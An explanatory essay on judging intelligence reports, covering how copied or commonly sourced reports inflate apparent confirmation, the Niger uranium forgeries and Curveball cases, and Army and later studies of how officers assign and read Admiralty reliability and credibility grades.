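Repetition can have the same effect within one government. *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), by the presidential commission that investigated US intelligence on Iraq's weapons (the WMD Commission), criticised the short articles that the president received every morning. Daily articles on one topic looked like accumulating confirmation, even when they all relied on a single source.

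### Counting one report three times

Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the boats docked, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three reports of their arrival come in, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the reader can multiply the ratios:

1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, a probability of about 88%

If all three go back to the clerk, only one of them counts:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of about 31%

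A reader who misses the common origin will be fairly confident of something that probably didn't happen.

The general rule covers both cases:

ratio for two reports = ratio of the first × ratio of the second, given that the first has arrived

If the witnesses are independent, the second report's ratio is still 4 after the first report arrives. A pure copy of the first report would have arrived whether or not the boats had come, so its ratio is 1.

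Most real cases lie between the two. Suppose each source would report the boats 80% of the time if they had come and 20% of the time if they hadn't, which gives the ratio of 4. The grader suspects that the second source may have repeated the first. The table shows how much the second report then adds, starting from the same odds of 1 to 9.

| Chance that the second source copied | Ratio of the second report | Probability after both reports |
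|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 64% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 57% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 49% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 31% |

A fairly small suspicion of copying does a lot of damage. At 25%, the second report has lost almost half of its ratio.

Sources can also share an informant without copying each other. Suppose the clerk, a barman and a customs officer all heard about the boats from the same dockhand. The dockhand is right 90% of the time whether or not the boats came, and each of the three correctly passes on what he said 90% of the time. Each report alone has a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. Multiplying the three ratios as if the reports were independent gives about 95, but the correct combined ratio is 8.9. More people repeating the dockhand's story would make it more certain that he told it, but the ratio could never exceed 9, which is the ratio for hearing it from him directly. With prior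 odds of 1 to 9, even a hundred such reports would raise the probability from 10% to no more than 50%. A shared document sets the same kind of limit, and so does shared training material when two AI models agree.

A shared motive is harder to spot, because the sources may never have met. Suppose there is a 20% chance that exiles believe stories about weapons win asylum, and that if they do, they will all tell such stories, true or not. If they don't, each exile's report has the usual ratio of 4. Across both possibilities, three matching stories have a combined ratio of about 3, which is less than the ratio for one story from an exile who certainly had no such motive. The third story slightly lowers the combined ratio, because so much agreement makes the motive more likely.

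Tucker's *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical essay on how intelligence services learn from what people tell them, gives an example from Lebanon. Before Israel invaded in 1982, the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, relied on Maronite Christian sources who promised that the population would welcome Israeli troops. The losing side in a civil war usually wants a foreign army to join in, so such sources would probably have said this whether or not it was true.

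Tucker defines sources as independent when no information passes between them. The exiles in the example would meet that definition, so Tucker deals with their motives separately, by asking how likely they were to agree without a common source. It is simpler for a grader to say that the exiles' errors have a common origin and that the exiles do not confirm one another.

Tucker's definition does settle a different kind of case. Suppose several witnesses have agreed to keep a secret, and an investigator gets one of them to talk. The investigator tells the others that the secret is out, but not what the first witness revealed, and they talk too. The first statement caused the later ones but gave the other witnesses nothing to copy, so their accounts can still confirm it.

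### What weak witnesses can establish

Checking independence matters because agreement between independent sources can be strong evidence even when each source is unreliable. In an example of Tucker's, an officer wants a seven-digit code. A source can't remember it but, when pressed, blurts out seven digits that he doesn't himself believe are right. Then another source, who has had no contact with him, blurts out the same seven digits. If both were guessing at random, the chance of a match would be 1 in 10 million. Once the officer has ruled out other explanations, such as a taxi number familiar to both sources, it is reasonable to think that both half remembered the real code.

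Tucker concludes that when a match is this improbable, it hardly matters how reliable each witness is. That is nearly right, but the witnesses do need some knowledge. Suppose each has a chance *r* of recalling the code and otherwise picks one of the 10 million possibilities at random. After two matching answers, the odds that they are correct are roughly

10,000,000 × (r / (1 − r))²

If *r* is 1%, a single answer has about a 1% chance of being correct, but the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that two matching answers are correct. If *r* is 1 in 10,000, two matching answers have only about a 9% chance of being correct, because a lucky match is then more likely than two correct memories. If neither source ever knew the code, their agreement is a very unlikely coincidence and isn't evidence that the answer is correct.

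The argument is much weaker for questions with few possible answers. Two people guessing whether the boats came will agree half the time, and eight guessers would have to agree before the chance of an accidental match fell below 1%. (Tucker's figure is seven, because it includes the chance that the first guesser picks the answer in question.) Officers therefore have good reason to ask for details. If two witnesses each mention, without prompting, that the second boat had a torn awning and tied up facing the sea, their agreement is much stronger evidence than two reports of "patrol boats".

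Detail does not make a story more credible when it comes from only one witness. A detailed story is less likely to be true than a vague one, since more of it can be wrong, and a fabricator can invent as many details as he likes. Tucker thinks people trust detail from a single witness because they are used to trusting detailed accounts that several witnesses share.

Even a close match between accounts shows only that they have a common origin, which might be the event itself, a rumour or a forgery.

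### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, the CIA received three reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq yellowcake, a uranium concentrate made from ore. All three came from one foreign intelligence service. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the press widely reported that the service was Italian.

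At first, CIA analysts were careful about this. The CIA's *Iraq* (2001), a brief dated 18 October, noted that no other source corroborated the sale. The CIA's *Iraq-Niger* (2002), dated 14 February, said that the information came "exclusively" from a foreign service's report and that analysts were trying to find out whether anyone could corroborate it. The last of the three reports, the CIA's *Additional Details on Agreement for Niger to Sell Uranium to Iraq* (2002), followed on 25 March. In the released copy, the only visible description of the source is "a foreign government service", so a reader couldn't tell whether the service had three informants, one informant or a document.

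Other governments then seemed to know about the deal. In September 2002 the British government published a claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. In November a French official told American diplomats that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, so anyone who simply counted governments would have reached three.

The papers behind the story had already reached the Americans in October 2002, when an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the supposed sale. According to the WMD Commission, the CIA's analysts did not get copies until months later and were slow to examine them. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies from the United States, its experts concluded at once that they were forgeries. The signatures were false and some officials had the wrong titles. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July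 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

That wrong weekday is a useful clue because it also appeared in one of the three intelligence reports. Two honest accounts of a real meeting might well agree on the date, but they would be unlikely to get the weekday wrong in the same way. The CIA concluded that the foreign service's reports had come from the forged documents, and recalled all three in April 2003. In early March the US government had also learned that France's initial assessment rested on the same documents, so the Italian and French information, which had seemed to come from two services, came from one set of forged papers.

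The agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced the forgery to the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003. The CIA agreed with him four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. President Bush had already used the uranium claim in his January State of the Union address, attributing it to the British.

The British claim should not be listed as an echo of the forged documents, because PBS (2004) reported that a British committee under Lord Butler had found that it did not rest on them. That finding doesn't show that the claim was true. In June 2003 the CIA told its director that, without the forged documents, there was too little reporting to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

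### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, whom the National Security Archive (2007) identifies as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. He claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed the results to a branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which issued almost 100 reports based on what he said between January 2000 and September 2001.

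In October 2002, US agencies gave their joint view of Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate. They cited several sources for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. The WMD Commission later found that about 100 of the reports behind this claim came from Curveball, and that three other people had supplied one each.

Those three gave little support. The first was an asylum seeker who reported mobile facilities in June 2001 and contradicted himself in October 2003. The second was a defector whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group, had brought to the Americans. US officials had declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts started using it again in July. Details about the third are still secret, but the commission describes all three as problematic.

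The commission did not show that any of these people got their story from Curveball, so it would be wrong to treat all four as a single source. Tucker thinks that if the services had traced the stories about Iraq's weapons, they would probably have found that the stories came from political organisations in the West. That fits the defector from the Iraqi National Congress, but not Curveball. After the war, the CIA found no sign that the group had directed or influenced him, and suspected he had lied to get permanent asylum.

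Curveball's reports seemed to gain support in a circular way as they were passed around. In December 2002 a CIA official drafted a memorandum on his reliability. It cited favourable judgments from several foreign services and a 2001 meeting at which all the services present had called his core reporting reliable. But at least one of those services was also receiving his reports, so its approval was not independent confirmation. In April 2002 that service had privately told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

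Britain probably relied on Curveball too, in which case its agreement with the United States about the mobile plants was not independent confirmation. According to the Iraq Inquiry, every British assessment that Iraq was producing biological agents depended on intelligence about mobile facilities. The main source had been reporting since 2000, and British officers had no direct access to him. Both details match Curveball. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) announced that Britain's Secret Intelligence Service had formally withdrawn the reporting, which had come from a foreign service.

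In the autumn of 2002, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the German service heard that Curveball might be a fabricator. He passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agency had other evidence. He told the commission that he could not have imagined Curveball was "it".

A hundred reports from one person can't remove the possibility that he made everything up. Suppose the analysts had put that possibility at 5%, and a fabricator would have told the same story whether or not the plants existed. The combined likelihood ratio of his reports could then never exceed 1 / 0.05 = 20. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the probability that the plants existed could not rise above 69%, however many reports he supplied. A second witness with his own knowledge of the plants could have raised it further.

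Some evidence appeared to support Curveball. Satellite images showed the buildings he had described, where he said they were. One CIA officer objected that this proved only that he had been there, and that he could have learned other things from published sources. She was right to separate his knowledge of the sites from his claims about weapons, because the images could not show what anyone had done inside the buildings.

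The story collapsed when investigators reached Iraq after the invasion. The supposed designers of the mobile plants had never heard of Curveball. His former managers said he had been fired in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had started in their office. He had described an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed he was abroad at the time. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain why satellite images showed a wall across the route his mobile plants were supposed to take. Two foreign services had noticed this problem in 2001. The CIA recalled his reports in May 2004.

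### Tracing a report to its origin

The most direct check is to ask who first observed the event and who then told whom. For the patrol boats, the grader would write down the chain for each report, such as dockhand to clerk to officer, and look for a person or document that appears in both. If a chain can be traced only as far as "a partner service", the grader can't be certain the sources are different and so shouldn't give a 1. It also helps to know whether the sources could have talked to each other. Tucker notes that hostile sources are more likely to be independent than friendly ones, and that phone records may show whether two people were in contact.

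When the chain is hidden, the grader can compare the reports. Paraphrasing changes the wording but often keeps unusual spellings, round numbers and mistakes. Suppose patrol boat 14 docked, and two reports call it boat 41. If one witness in 50 would make that mistake, two independent witnesses would both make it in one case in 2,500. If one copied the other, only the first would have to make the mistake, so both reports would contain it in one case in 50. The shared mistake is therefore 50 times as likely if one report was copied from the other. A grader who had put the chance of copying at 10% should now put it at about 85%.

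Differences between accounts are weaker evidence of independence. Two people who really watched the boats will usually disagree about something, such as the time or the number of sailors on deck, and they may describe a gun with different levels of expertise. But Tucker warns that someone planning a deception can add a few contradictions to make the accounts look independent.

Both checks are much easier if every report has a lasting identifier for its source, such as "source 417", and the number of the original report. Anyone who paraphrases the report has to keep both. Without them, even reports from a source that a service has already exposed can come back into use. The WMD Commission found that analysts had to remember that the defector from the Iraqi National Congress was a fabricator, and then recognise his reports, which did not always make clear that he was the source.

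However, identifiers also help anyone trying to find the source. A reader who collects everything from source 417 might notice that the source knows about the northern pier, the cargo lists and the harbour master's new deputy. Very few people know about all three, and the clerk is one of them. Being identified can put a source or their family in serious danger. Before Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003, CIA officers warned that exposing Curveball would get the family he had left in Iraq killed.

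One compromise is to ask the other service only whether the same person is behind both reports. The other service can answer without giving a name, although a yes still reveals one of its sources to the grader. An honest no can still mislead, because a forger may have sold the same papers to both services through different people. The question should therefore also cover documents and informants further back in the chain.

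Intelligence services sometimes refuse to answer, and the reasons they give are not always true. The German service told the Americans that they could not meet Curveball, in part because he supposedly spoke no English. When an American officer met him for a medical check in May 2000, Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

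## Whether graders keep the two grades apart

Most of the evidence on whether officers follow the rule to grade reliability and credibility separately comes from US Army studies of the 1960s and 1970s. Officers in those studies tended to give matching grades, meaning a letter and number at the same level of their scales, such as B2 or C3. Icard concludes that officers mix up the two scales. That may be true, but careful graders would also produce many matching grades.

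### Ratings from field exercises

The best-known figures come from Baker, McKendry and Mace, in *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968). They studied ratings that officers gave to incoming reports during US Army field exercises with the Tactical Operations System, a computer system for battlefield information. According to Samet, fewer than half of the reports had any rating at all. Icard gives the counts for 695 joint ratings:

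| Joint rating | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| B2 | 518 | 75% |
| Other matching grades (A1, C3, D4, E5, F6) | 90 | 13% |
| Number further down its scale than the letter, such as B3 | 75 | 11% |
| Letter further down its scale than the number, such as C2 | 12 | 2% |

In all, 608 of the 695 ratings matched, or 87%. The officers never used 21 of the 36 possible ratings.

Much of the 87% comes from the popularity of B and 2, which makes it weaker evidence that officers copied one grade from the other. If an officer independently gave 80% of reports a B and 80% a 2, 64% of the reports would get a B2 by chance. The real totals can't have been very different. At least 518 reports had a B and at least 518 had a 2, and the 87 mismatched ratings could add no more than 87 to the two totals combined. If letters and numbers with such totals were paired at random, they would match between 56% and 69%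 of the time. The grades were therefore related, but less strongly than the 87% suggests.

Of the mismatched reports, 75 had a number further down its scale than the letter, and only 12 had the reverse. An officer who started from the source's letter and marked the number down when a story looked odd would produce this pattern. So would an officer who graded the two separately, because a B source's report can get only one number better than 2 but four further down the scale.

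### Ratings with a model answer

Nobody can tell from the field counts which grades the reports deserved. Baker and Mace had a standard to compare with in their follow-up, *Certitude Judgments Revisited*, because officers on an intelligence course rated reports for which the school had its own answers. This is the study, mentioned earlier, in which about 15% of the letters and 49% of the numbers differed from the school's. (Icard credits these figures to the 1968 study, but Samet, whose work came from the same Army research institute, assigns them to the follow-up.)

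Copying could produce a gap of about this size. Suppose the letter and number match in the school's answers for half of the reports, and a student gets 85% of the letters right and always writes the number that matches the letter. The student would get 50% to 58% of the numbers wrong, mostly on reports where the school's letter and number don't match. However, a student who graded the two separately could also get half of the numbers wrong, because the credibility definitions often allow more than one answer. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know how many of the wrong numbers matched the student's letter, which Samet's summary of the study doesn't give.

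The flow chart that failed to improve these ratings was probably one of two that Ringel, Baker and colleagues describe in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (1969). Their laboratory's field branch in Germany based one chart on the Army's field manual, and the other included suggestions from teachers at the intelligence school in Oberammergau. Officers who used the charts were also no faster.

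A chart with separate questions about the source and the report failed to help the officers, which suggests that mixing up the scales was not their only difficulty. Ringel and colleagues blamed lack of time, concluding that even with a chart, an intelligence officer in the field "does not have time for such a rating schema".

### Fifty scales instead of two

For *The Structure of Combat Intelligence Ratings* (1978), Miron, Patten and Halpin asked 21 trained and 34 untrained Army intelligence personnel to rate 40 reports on 50 scales, including the standard ones for reliability and accuracy. They then looked at how the scales were related. If people judge the source and the content separately, some reports should score well on one and badly on the other.

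According to the Army Research Institute's *Abstracts of ARI Research Publications, FY 1978* (1980), the participants did not distinguish accuracy from reliability. Their ratings instead reflected three qualities that the researchers tentatively called accuracy, relevance and directness. Later writers sometimes cite this study as showing that graders use the source's reliability as a clue to the report's credibility but not the other way round. The abstract doesn't include that more specific finding. Participants could have failed to separate the two because either judgment influenced the other, or because a general impression of the report influenced both.

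Halpin, Moses and Johnson repeated the exercise with two groups of 28 captains. One group rated 40 messages from the Battle of the Bulge, the German offensive of December 1944, and the other rated 40 from an invented conflict. In both groups the ratings mainly reflected truth and a mixture of relevance, importance and threat. Neither directness, the third quality in the earlier study, nor the reliability of the source was a major factor.

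These results suggest that officers reading a message think mostly about whether it is true and whether it matters. The results are weaker evidence of how officers would treat a source they knew. An officer with the harbour clerk's file can grade the clerk on twenty checked reports, but a reader with only the text of a message has to guess the source's reliability from the same words that make the story sound true or false, so the two ratings are almost bound to agree.

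### What officers expected

Samet asked his 37 captains how they thought the two grades were related. He told them to imagine a terminal in an intelligence centre where a computer fault had deleted half of every joint rating. A captain who could see that a source was a B, for example, had to estimate the chance that the missing number was a 4. The captains did this for all 36 combinations, then again with the number visible and the letter missing. They repeated the whole task two weeks later.

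Ten of the captains answered as if the two grades were unrelated, giving each of the six possible grades the same chance whatever the visible grade was. The other 27 thought the matching grade was the most likely and that grades further from it were less likely. For a C source, they expected a 3 most often and a 2 more often than a 1.

The 27 captains seem to have treated F as a bad mark, though their expectations were fairly mild. Their estimates for the six possible credibility grades did not add up to 100%, so Samet rescaled them. After rescaling, their average estimate of the chance that a report from an F source had a 6 was 27%, compared with 17% for someone with no idea. The average was 21% for a 5 and only 9% for a 1.

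The 27 were predicting grades, not assigning them, so their answers don't show that they break the rule. A captain who always grades separately can still expect reports from A sources to get good credibility grades. The ten who saw no connection may have taken the manual's word "independent" too literally. The rule requires two separate decisions, but the results can still be related. Giving every number the same chance is also a poor forecast, because officers in the field exercises often chose a 2.

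Samet also asked the captains directly whether they felt they could "truly make the two judgments independently", and 24 of the 37 said no. This is better evidence of a real difficulty, because it concerns their own grading. But Samet had shown them the group's results from the first session shortly before they answered. Those results left out the officers who had treated the scales as unrelated, so matching grades were always the most likely in the tables the captains saw. This may have made some of them more willing to admit the difficulty, or led them to imagine it.

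### When matching grades are a mistake

Reliable sources send more true reports than unreliable ones, and true reports usually fit the other evidence better. Good letters for reliability and good numbers for credibility should therefore occur together even if every grader follows the rule to judge the two separately.

In a hypothetical example, two graders work in separate rooms. The first sees only the sources' files and gives each source a good or poor letter. The second sees the reports without names, along with everything else the service knows, and gives each report a good or poor number. Half of the reports come from sources who are right 90% of the time and get good letters, and the rest come from sources who are right 40% of the time and get poor letters. The second grader gives a good number to 80% of true reports and 20% of false ones.

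Good numbers for the better sources: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

Good numbers for the worse sources: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%

The two grades match for 65% of all reports, although neither grader could have influenced the other. If the grades were unrelated, they would match for 50%. A complete lack of correlation would suggest that at least one of the grades had little to do with the truth.

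Honest grading limits how often the two grades can match. Even if the second grader never made a mistake, the match in this example would rise only to 75%, because good sources are sometimes wrong and bad ones are sometimes right. We can't compare this figure directly with the 87% from the real exercises, which had six levels on each scale and very many B2s. But graders whose letters and numbers almost always agree are probably not judging reliability and credibility separately, unless their sources and reports are unusually uniform.

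An experiment could show whether graders keep the two grades apart. Two groups of officers would grade the same report about mines, using the same harbour file. One group would learn that the report came from the clerk, who has a B, and the other that it came from a source who has usually been wrong. If the officers follow the rule, both groups should give much the same numbers. If the first group mostly writes 3 and the second mostly writes 5, the source's reputation has affected the number. To test whether a report's credibility affects the source's letter, the researchers would keep the source's file the same and change the other evidence about the harbour.

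The next best test uses reports whose two correct grades don't match. A grader who mixes up the scales would do well on an A1 or an E5 but would tend to grade a B5 as a B3, or an E2 as an E4. Baker and Mace came closest to this test, since they had the school's answers, but we can't tell from an overall error rate of 49% whether the errors were of this kind.

Officers are most tempted to match the credibility number to the reliability letter when a source reports something entirely new, because the source's record is then the only guide to whether the report is true. Partly for this reason, Samet thinks it reasonable for officers to see the two grades as closely related. But an officer who grades such a report B2 instead of B6 still breaks the rule that the two grades be assigned separately.

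In the field exercises, officers can't often have given ratings like B6, which mean that the officer could grade the source but not the story. Ratings that combine a letter from A to E with a 6 are among the 75 in the third row of the table, so they made up at most 11% of the rated reports. That seems low, since patrols in a real war would often be the first to report something. But Ringel and colleagues note that exercise scripts rarely included "data without historical continuity", so there may have been few such reports to grade. Officers may also have left such reports unrated.

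The studies make some copying between the two grades likely, mainly because most of Samet's captains said they could not keep the judgments apart. The studies don't establish how common copying is or how much it changes the grades.

### Why B2 is so common

Copying explains why letters and numbers match, but not why three quarters of the joint ratings were B2 rather than, say, C3. Graders may choose B2 because it marks a report as worth using but leaves room for doubt, which makes it easier to defend to a superior. If an officer marks a report A1 and it turns out to be false, a superior may ask why the officer was so sure. An officer who marks a true warning D4 may have to explain why nobody acted on it.

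This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. We would expect cautious officers to give many B2s and few low grades, and they did. According to Samet, A1 and B2 together made up about 80% of the ratings, while C3, D4, E5 and F6 combined made up about 7%. But an officer who only wanted to avoid being wrong could have chosen F6, which makes no claim that anyone could later refute. Perhaps an officer who did that too often would seem not to be doing the job. Comparing officers' signed grades with anonymous ones would be a good test of the theory.

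Lack of time could have the same effect. An officer with a queue of messages might enter B2 out of habit, without worrying about blame. The large number of unrated reports fits this explanation better than the accountability one, since someone in a hurry would often skip the rating. It also fits the conclusion Ringel and colleagues drew from the flow charts.

Most of the B2s may have been right. Ringel and colleagues note that exercise scripts rarely included ambiguous messages or deliberate deception. In a war game where most messages come from the officer's own side and are true, "usually reliable" and "probably true" are reasonable grades for nearly all of them. If so, the 1968 figures are a poor guide to how officers grade paid informants or defectors, for whom the letter and the number are more likely to differ.

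The rating did little to help a reader choose among the 518 reports marked B2. If officers had used B2 as a default, even the difference between a B2 and a C3 might have reflected only how much time the grader had.

### A later study of police analysts

Icard still relied on the 1968 counts in 2024. Evidence from working analysts since 1968 is more limited, and some of it suggests that graders may not use the scales much. Joseph and Corkill (2011), in *Information evaluation*, report an 80-minute group interview with six intelligence analysts from the Western Australia Police. The Admiralty code was the only formal system the analysts knew, and they rarely used it.

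The analysts evaluated their information informally. They considered a source's history, ability and motives along with the relevance and credibility of the report, and they nearly always judged these in the context of the whole case. An analyst who works this way forms one overall opinion. If the analyst then has to give a letter and a number, both will probably come from that opinion, so they will tend to match even if the analyst never consciously copies one from the other.

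Unlike the officers in the Army exercises, these analysts said they took as long as they needed, so lack of time may not fully explain poor grading. Joseph and Corkill warn that the analysts may have exaggerated the importance of evaluation to avoid looking inadequate. They interviewed only six people and collected no grades, so they could not check how often the letters and numbers agreed.

The most useful finding is that the analysts had learned the Admiralty scale but not how to decide which grade a piece of information deserved. Their instructors had encouraged them to use personal judgment. An analyst who knows the labels but not the separate evidence each of the two grades depends on has little to go on except a general impression of the report.

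## How readers interpret a grade

A reader of a report marked B2 has to judge from the labels "usually reliable" and "probably true" how likely the report is to be true. Doctrine gives no percentages for these labels, so readers supply their own. The main experiments used ratings alone or invented reports, which could not be checked against real events, so they show how people interpret the grades but not whether those interpretations are right.

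### Two tasks for army captains

The most detailed figures come from other tasks that Samet gave his 37 captains in both sessions. In one, they learned that the enemy would definitely attack one of two camps. One report named camp X and another named camp Y. The captains knew only each report's joint rating and had to decide which camp the enemy was more likely to attack.

Each of the 100 pairs contained one report with the better letter and one with the better number, such as an A3 and a C1. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain favoured the better letter in most pairs in both sessions.

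The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the captains to assume that both grades were correct. A captain who also took the number literally, as the probability that the report was true, would have had little reason to look at the letter.

In another task, the captains imagined a report that the enemy would attack their own camp the next day. They estimated the chance of an attack for each of the 25 ratings from A1 to E5. The table gives their average estimates over both sessions.

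| Number | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| 5 | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

Moving from a 1 to a 5 lowered the estimate by 61 percentage points on average, while moving from an A to an E lowered it by 28. One step down in the number therefore lowered the estimate about as much as two steps down in the letter.

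The estimates fit the choices between camps fairly well. A captain who followed this table would have picked the report with the better number in 81 of the 100 pairs and the one with the better letter in 16, with three ties. The report with the better letter has the higher estimate only when the numbers are one level apart, as with an A2 (86%) compared with an E1 (75%). When the numbers are two or more levels apart, the report with the better number has the higher estimate, even if its source is rated E and the other source is rated A.

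Samet also asked the captains for estimates based on one grade alone. They gave 73% to a report from a B source and 79% to one marked 2, but 81% to a B2. Their estimate for an A1 was also higher than for an A or a 1 alone, and their estimate for an E5 was lower than for an E or a 5 alone. When the grades conflicted, the estimate fell between those for each grade alone. An E got 18% and a 1 got 93%, while an E1 got 75%, much closer to the estimate for the number. If they could have only one grade, 35 of the 37 captains would have chosen the number.

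These captains were probably more consistent than most officers, because Samet excluded 12 of the 49 who attended both sessions for giving some incoherent answers.

### Same order, different probabilities

The captains largely agreed on which ratings were better. Samet ranked the 25 ratings by each captain's estimates and compared every captain's ranking with every other's. The average correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that two captains put all the ratings in the same order. He also cites a 1967 study by Meeland and Rhyne in which people who collected, analysed and used intelligence agreed closely on the relative confidence each rating deserved.

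Some agreement is almost guaranteed. In 200 of the 300 possible pairs of ratings, the letter and number don't conflict, and anyone who understands the labels will put an A1 above a C3. Even if one captain ranked the ratings by number and used the letter only to break ties, while another did the opposite, their rankings would have a correlation of 0.38. The captains agreed much more than that, but 0.89 does not show that they all weighed the grades the same way. A captain who gave both grades equal weight would have a correlation of about 0.8 with one who went by the number first.

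The captains agreed far less on the probabilities. Estimates ranged from 40% to 80% both for a report marked 3, "possibly true", and for a report from a C source, "fairly reliable". For the 25 joint ratings, the highest and lowest estimates were about 45 percentage points apart on average. The captains agreed most about A1, which all of them put between 88% and 100%, and least about E1.

The ranges depend on the most extreme captains, so they exaggerate the typical disagreement. The average for a 3 was 61%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, which would put roughly two thirds of captains between 47% and 75%. Even that spread could change a decision. Suppose a port will close its shipping lane if the chance of mines is above 50%, and a report of mines arrives marked 3. One reader would close the lane and another would leave it open, although both would agree that the report is more credible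 than one marked 4.

Agreement on the order of the ratings may be enough for readers who only want to decide which reports to look at first. To decide whether to act on a report, they also need to know how likely it is to be true, and the rating conveys that poorly.

The wording of the labels may also have affected the estimates. The captains' averages for the five numbers alone were 93%, 79%, 61%, 38% and 21%. The largest drop, 23 points, is between 3 and 4, where the label changes from "possibly true" to "doubtfully true". Among the letters, the largest drop is between C and D, where "fairly reliable" becomes "not usually reliable". Readers may have taken the first three labels on each scale as favourable and the next two as unfavourable, but the other drops are not much smaller.

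Before the tasks, Samet tested the captains by removing words from the labels and asking them to fill the gaps. They averaged 64%, with those who had used the scales before the course scoring 71% and the others 55%. The captains could consult the manual during the later tasks, but readers at work may have to rely on their memory of the labels and on the ordinary meaning of words like "fairly".

### How much each grade counts

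More recent experiments found a smaller difference between the letter's influence and the number's. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British), then repeated the experiment with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. About 62% of the analysts already knew the scales, compared with 13% of the public.

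Each participant saw six joint ratings, one at a time, with no report attached. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge how accurate, informative and trustworthy a piece of information with that rating would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Better letters and better numbers both raised the scores on all four questions by similar amounts overall.

Some of the ratings were mirror images, such as A5 and E1, which combine the best grade on one scale with the worst on the other. A reader who gives reliability and credibility equal weight should score A5 and E1 about the same. The table compares the captains' average estimates with the results for the analysts and the public. "Higher" means the difference was statistically significant.

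| Pair | Captains: chance of attack | Analysts: accuracy | Analysts: trustworthiness | Public: trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 and E1 | 38% and 75% | E1 higher | A5 higher | A5 higher |
| A3 and C1 | 74% and 87% | No clear difference | A3 higher | No clear difference |
| C5 and E3 | 25% and 40% | No clear difference | C5 higher | C5 higher |

The public's accuracy scores showed no clear difference for any of these pairs, nor did either group's ratings of how informative the information was or how likely they were to use it. An experiment can miss a small difference, so the two grades may not have had exactly equal weight. But if the analysts had treated A5 and E1 as differently as the captains did, a sample of 74 should have made that obvious. The difference in the analysts' accuracy scores was small.

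The source mattered more when Kelly and colleagues asked about trustworthiness, even though their question was about the information. People may apply the word to a person out of habit. A colleague who passes on an A5 report as "trustworthy" might be referring to the letter, while a listener assumes that the story is probably true.

A better number also raised the scores more when the report came from a reliable source (A) than when it came from an unreliable one (E). Samet's captains didn't show this pattern. Moving from a 5 to a 1 added 58 points for an A source and 61 for an E source.

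Analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers, so the results probably reflect how people ordinarily understand the labels more than special training. This conclusion is tentative because more than a third of the analysts did not know the scales either.

### Why the captains relied more on the number

Samet asked captains whether the enemy would attack a camp, while Kelly and colleagues asked analysts about an unspecified piece of information. Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's plausible reports gave the captains a context that the analysts lacked. A captain who imagines an attack may first wonder whether other information points to one, which is what the credibility number rates.

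Samet's captains also saw an older label for a 1, "confirmed by other sources", while Kelly and colleagues used NATO's 2016 label, "completely credible". If other sources have confirmed an attack, it matters less that this source is unreliable, so the captains had less reason to worry about the E rating.

The label for level 1 can't explain the whole difference. Without the level 1 row of the captains' table, each step down in the number still lowers the estimate by about 16 points, compared with about 7 for each step down in the letter. The captains' scale was also called "accuracy", not "credibility". That name may have mattered at every level because it sounds like a direct answer to whether a report is true. In the later study, the only mirror pair that favoured the better number came from the analysts' answers about accuracy.

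The response format may also have affected the results. Samet's captains entered all 25 probabilities in a single grid, which made it easy to apply one rule throughout. Kelly and colleagues showed the ratings one by one in random order, and participants answered with a slider that started at 50 each time. Participants who were unsure about a conflicting rating might have left the slider near the middle, which would make A5 and E1 look more alike.

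Researchers would have to change the labels, the question and the layout one at a time to separate these explanations. Until then, the safest conclusion is that the number can outweigh the letter in some settings but not all.

### Which reports people would use

Kelly and colleagues also found that, for each of the ratings A1, A5, E1 and E5, participants who scored the rating higher for accuracy said they were more likely to use the information. Informativeness also helped to predict use, but only for E1 among analysts and for every rating except A1 among the public.

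Participants scored accuracy and likelihood of use one straight after the other for each rating. This may explain part of the relationship, by encouraging similar answers. Participants also had no reports to read, so they could not judge how informative the content was.

If readers choose information mainly by its probable accuracy, they may neglect unlikely warnings such as the clerk's report about mines. But the experiments do not show that an analyst would ignore such a report, because an analyst who saw the word "mines" might use the report whatever its rating.

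### Reading the same rating twice

An A5 gives the reader two conflicting signals, so people might be less sure how to interpret it than they are with an A1 or an E5. If so, their answers should change more when they see the same rating again. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, tested this in two experiments with just over fifty analysts in total. The analysts estimated from each rating how likely the information was to be accurate, and judged some ratings twice.

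The analysts' answers changed less when the letter and number matched, as in A1 and E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 and E1. Conflict therefore seemed to make readers less consistent. The analysts did not appear to weigh the letter and the number differently.

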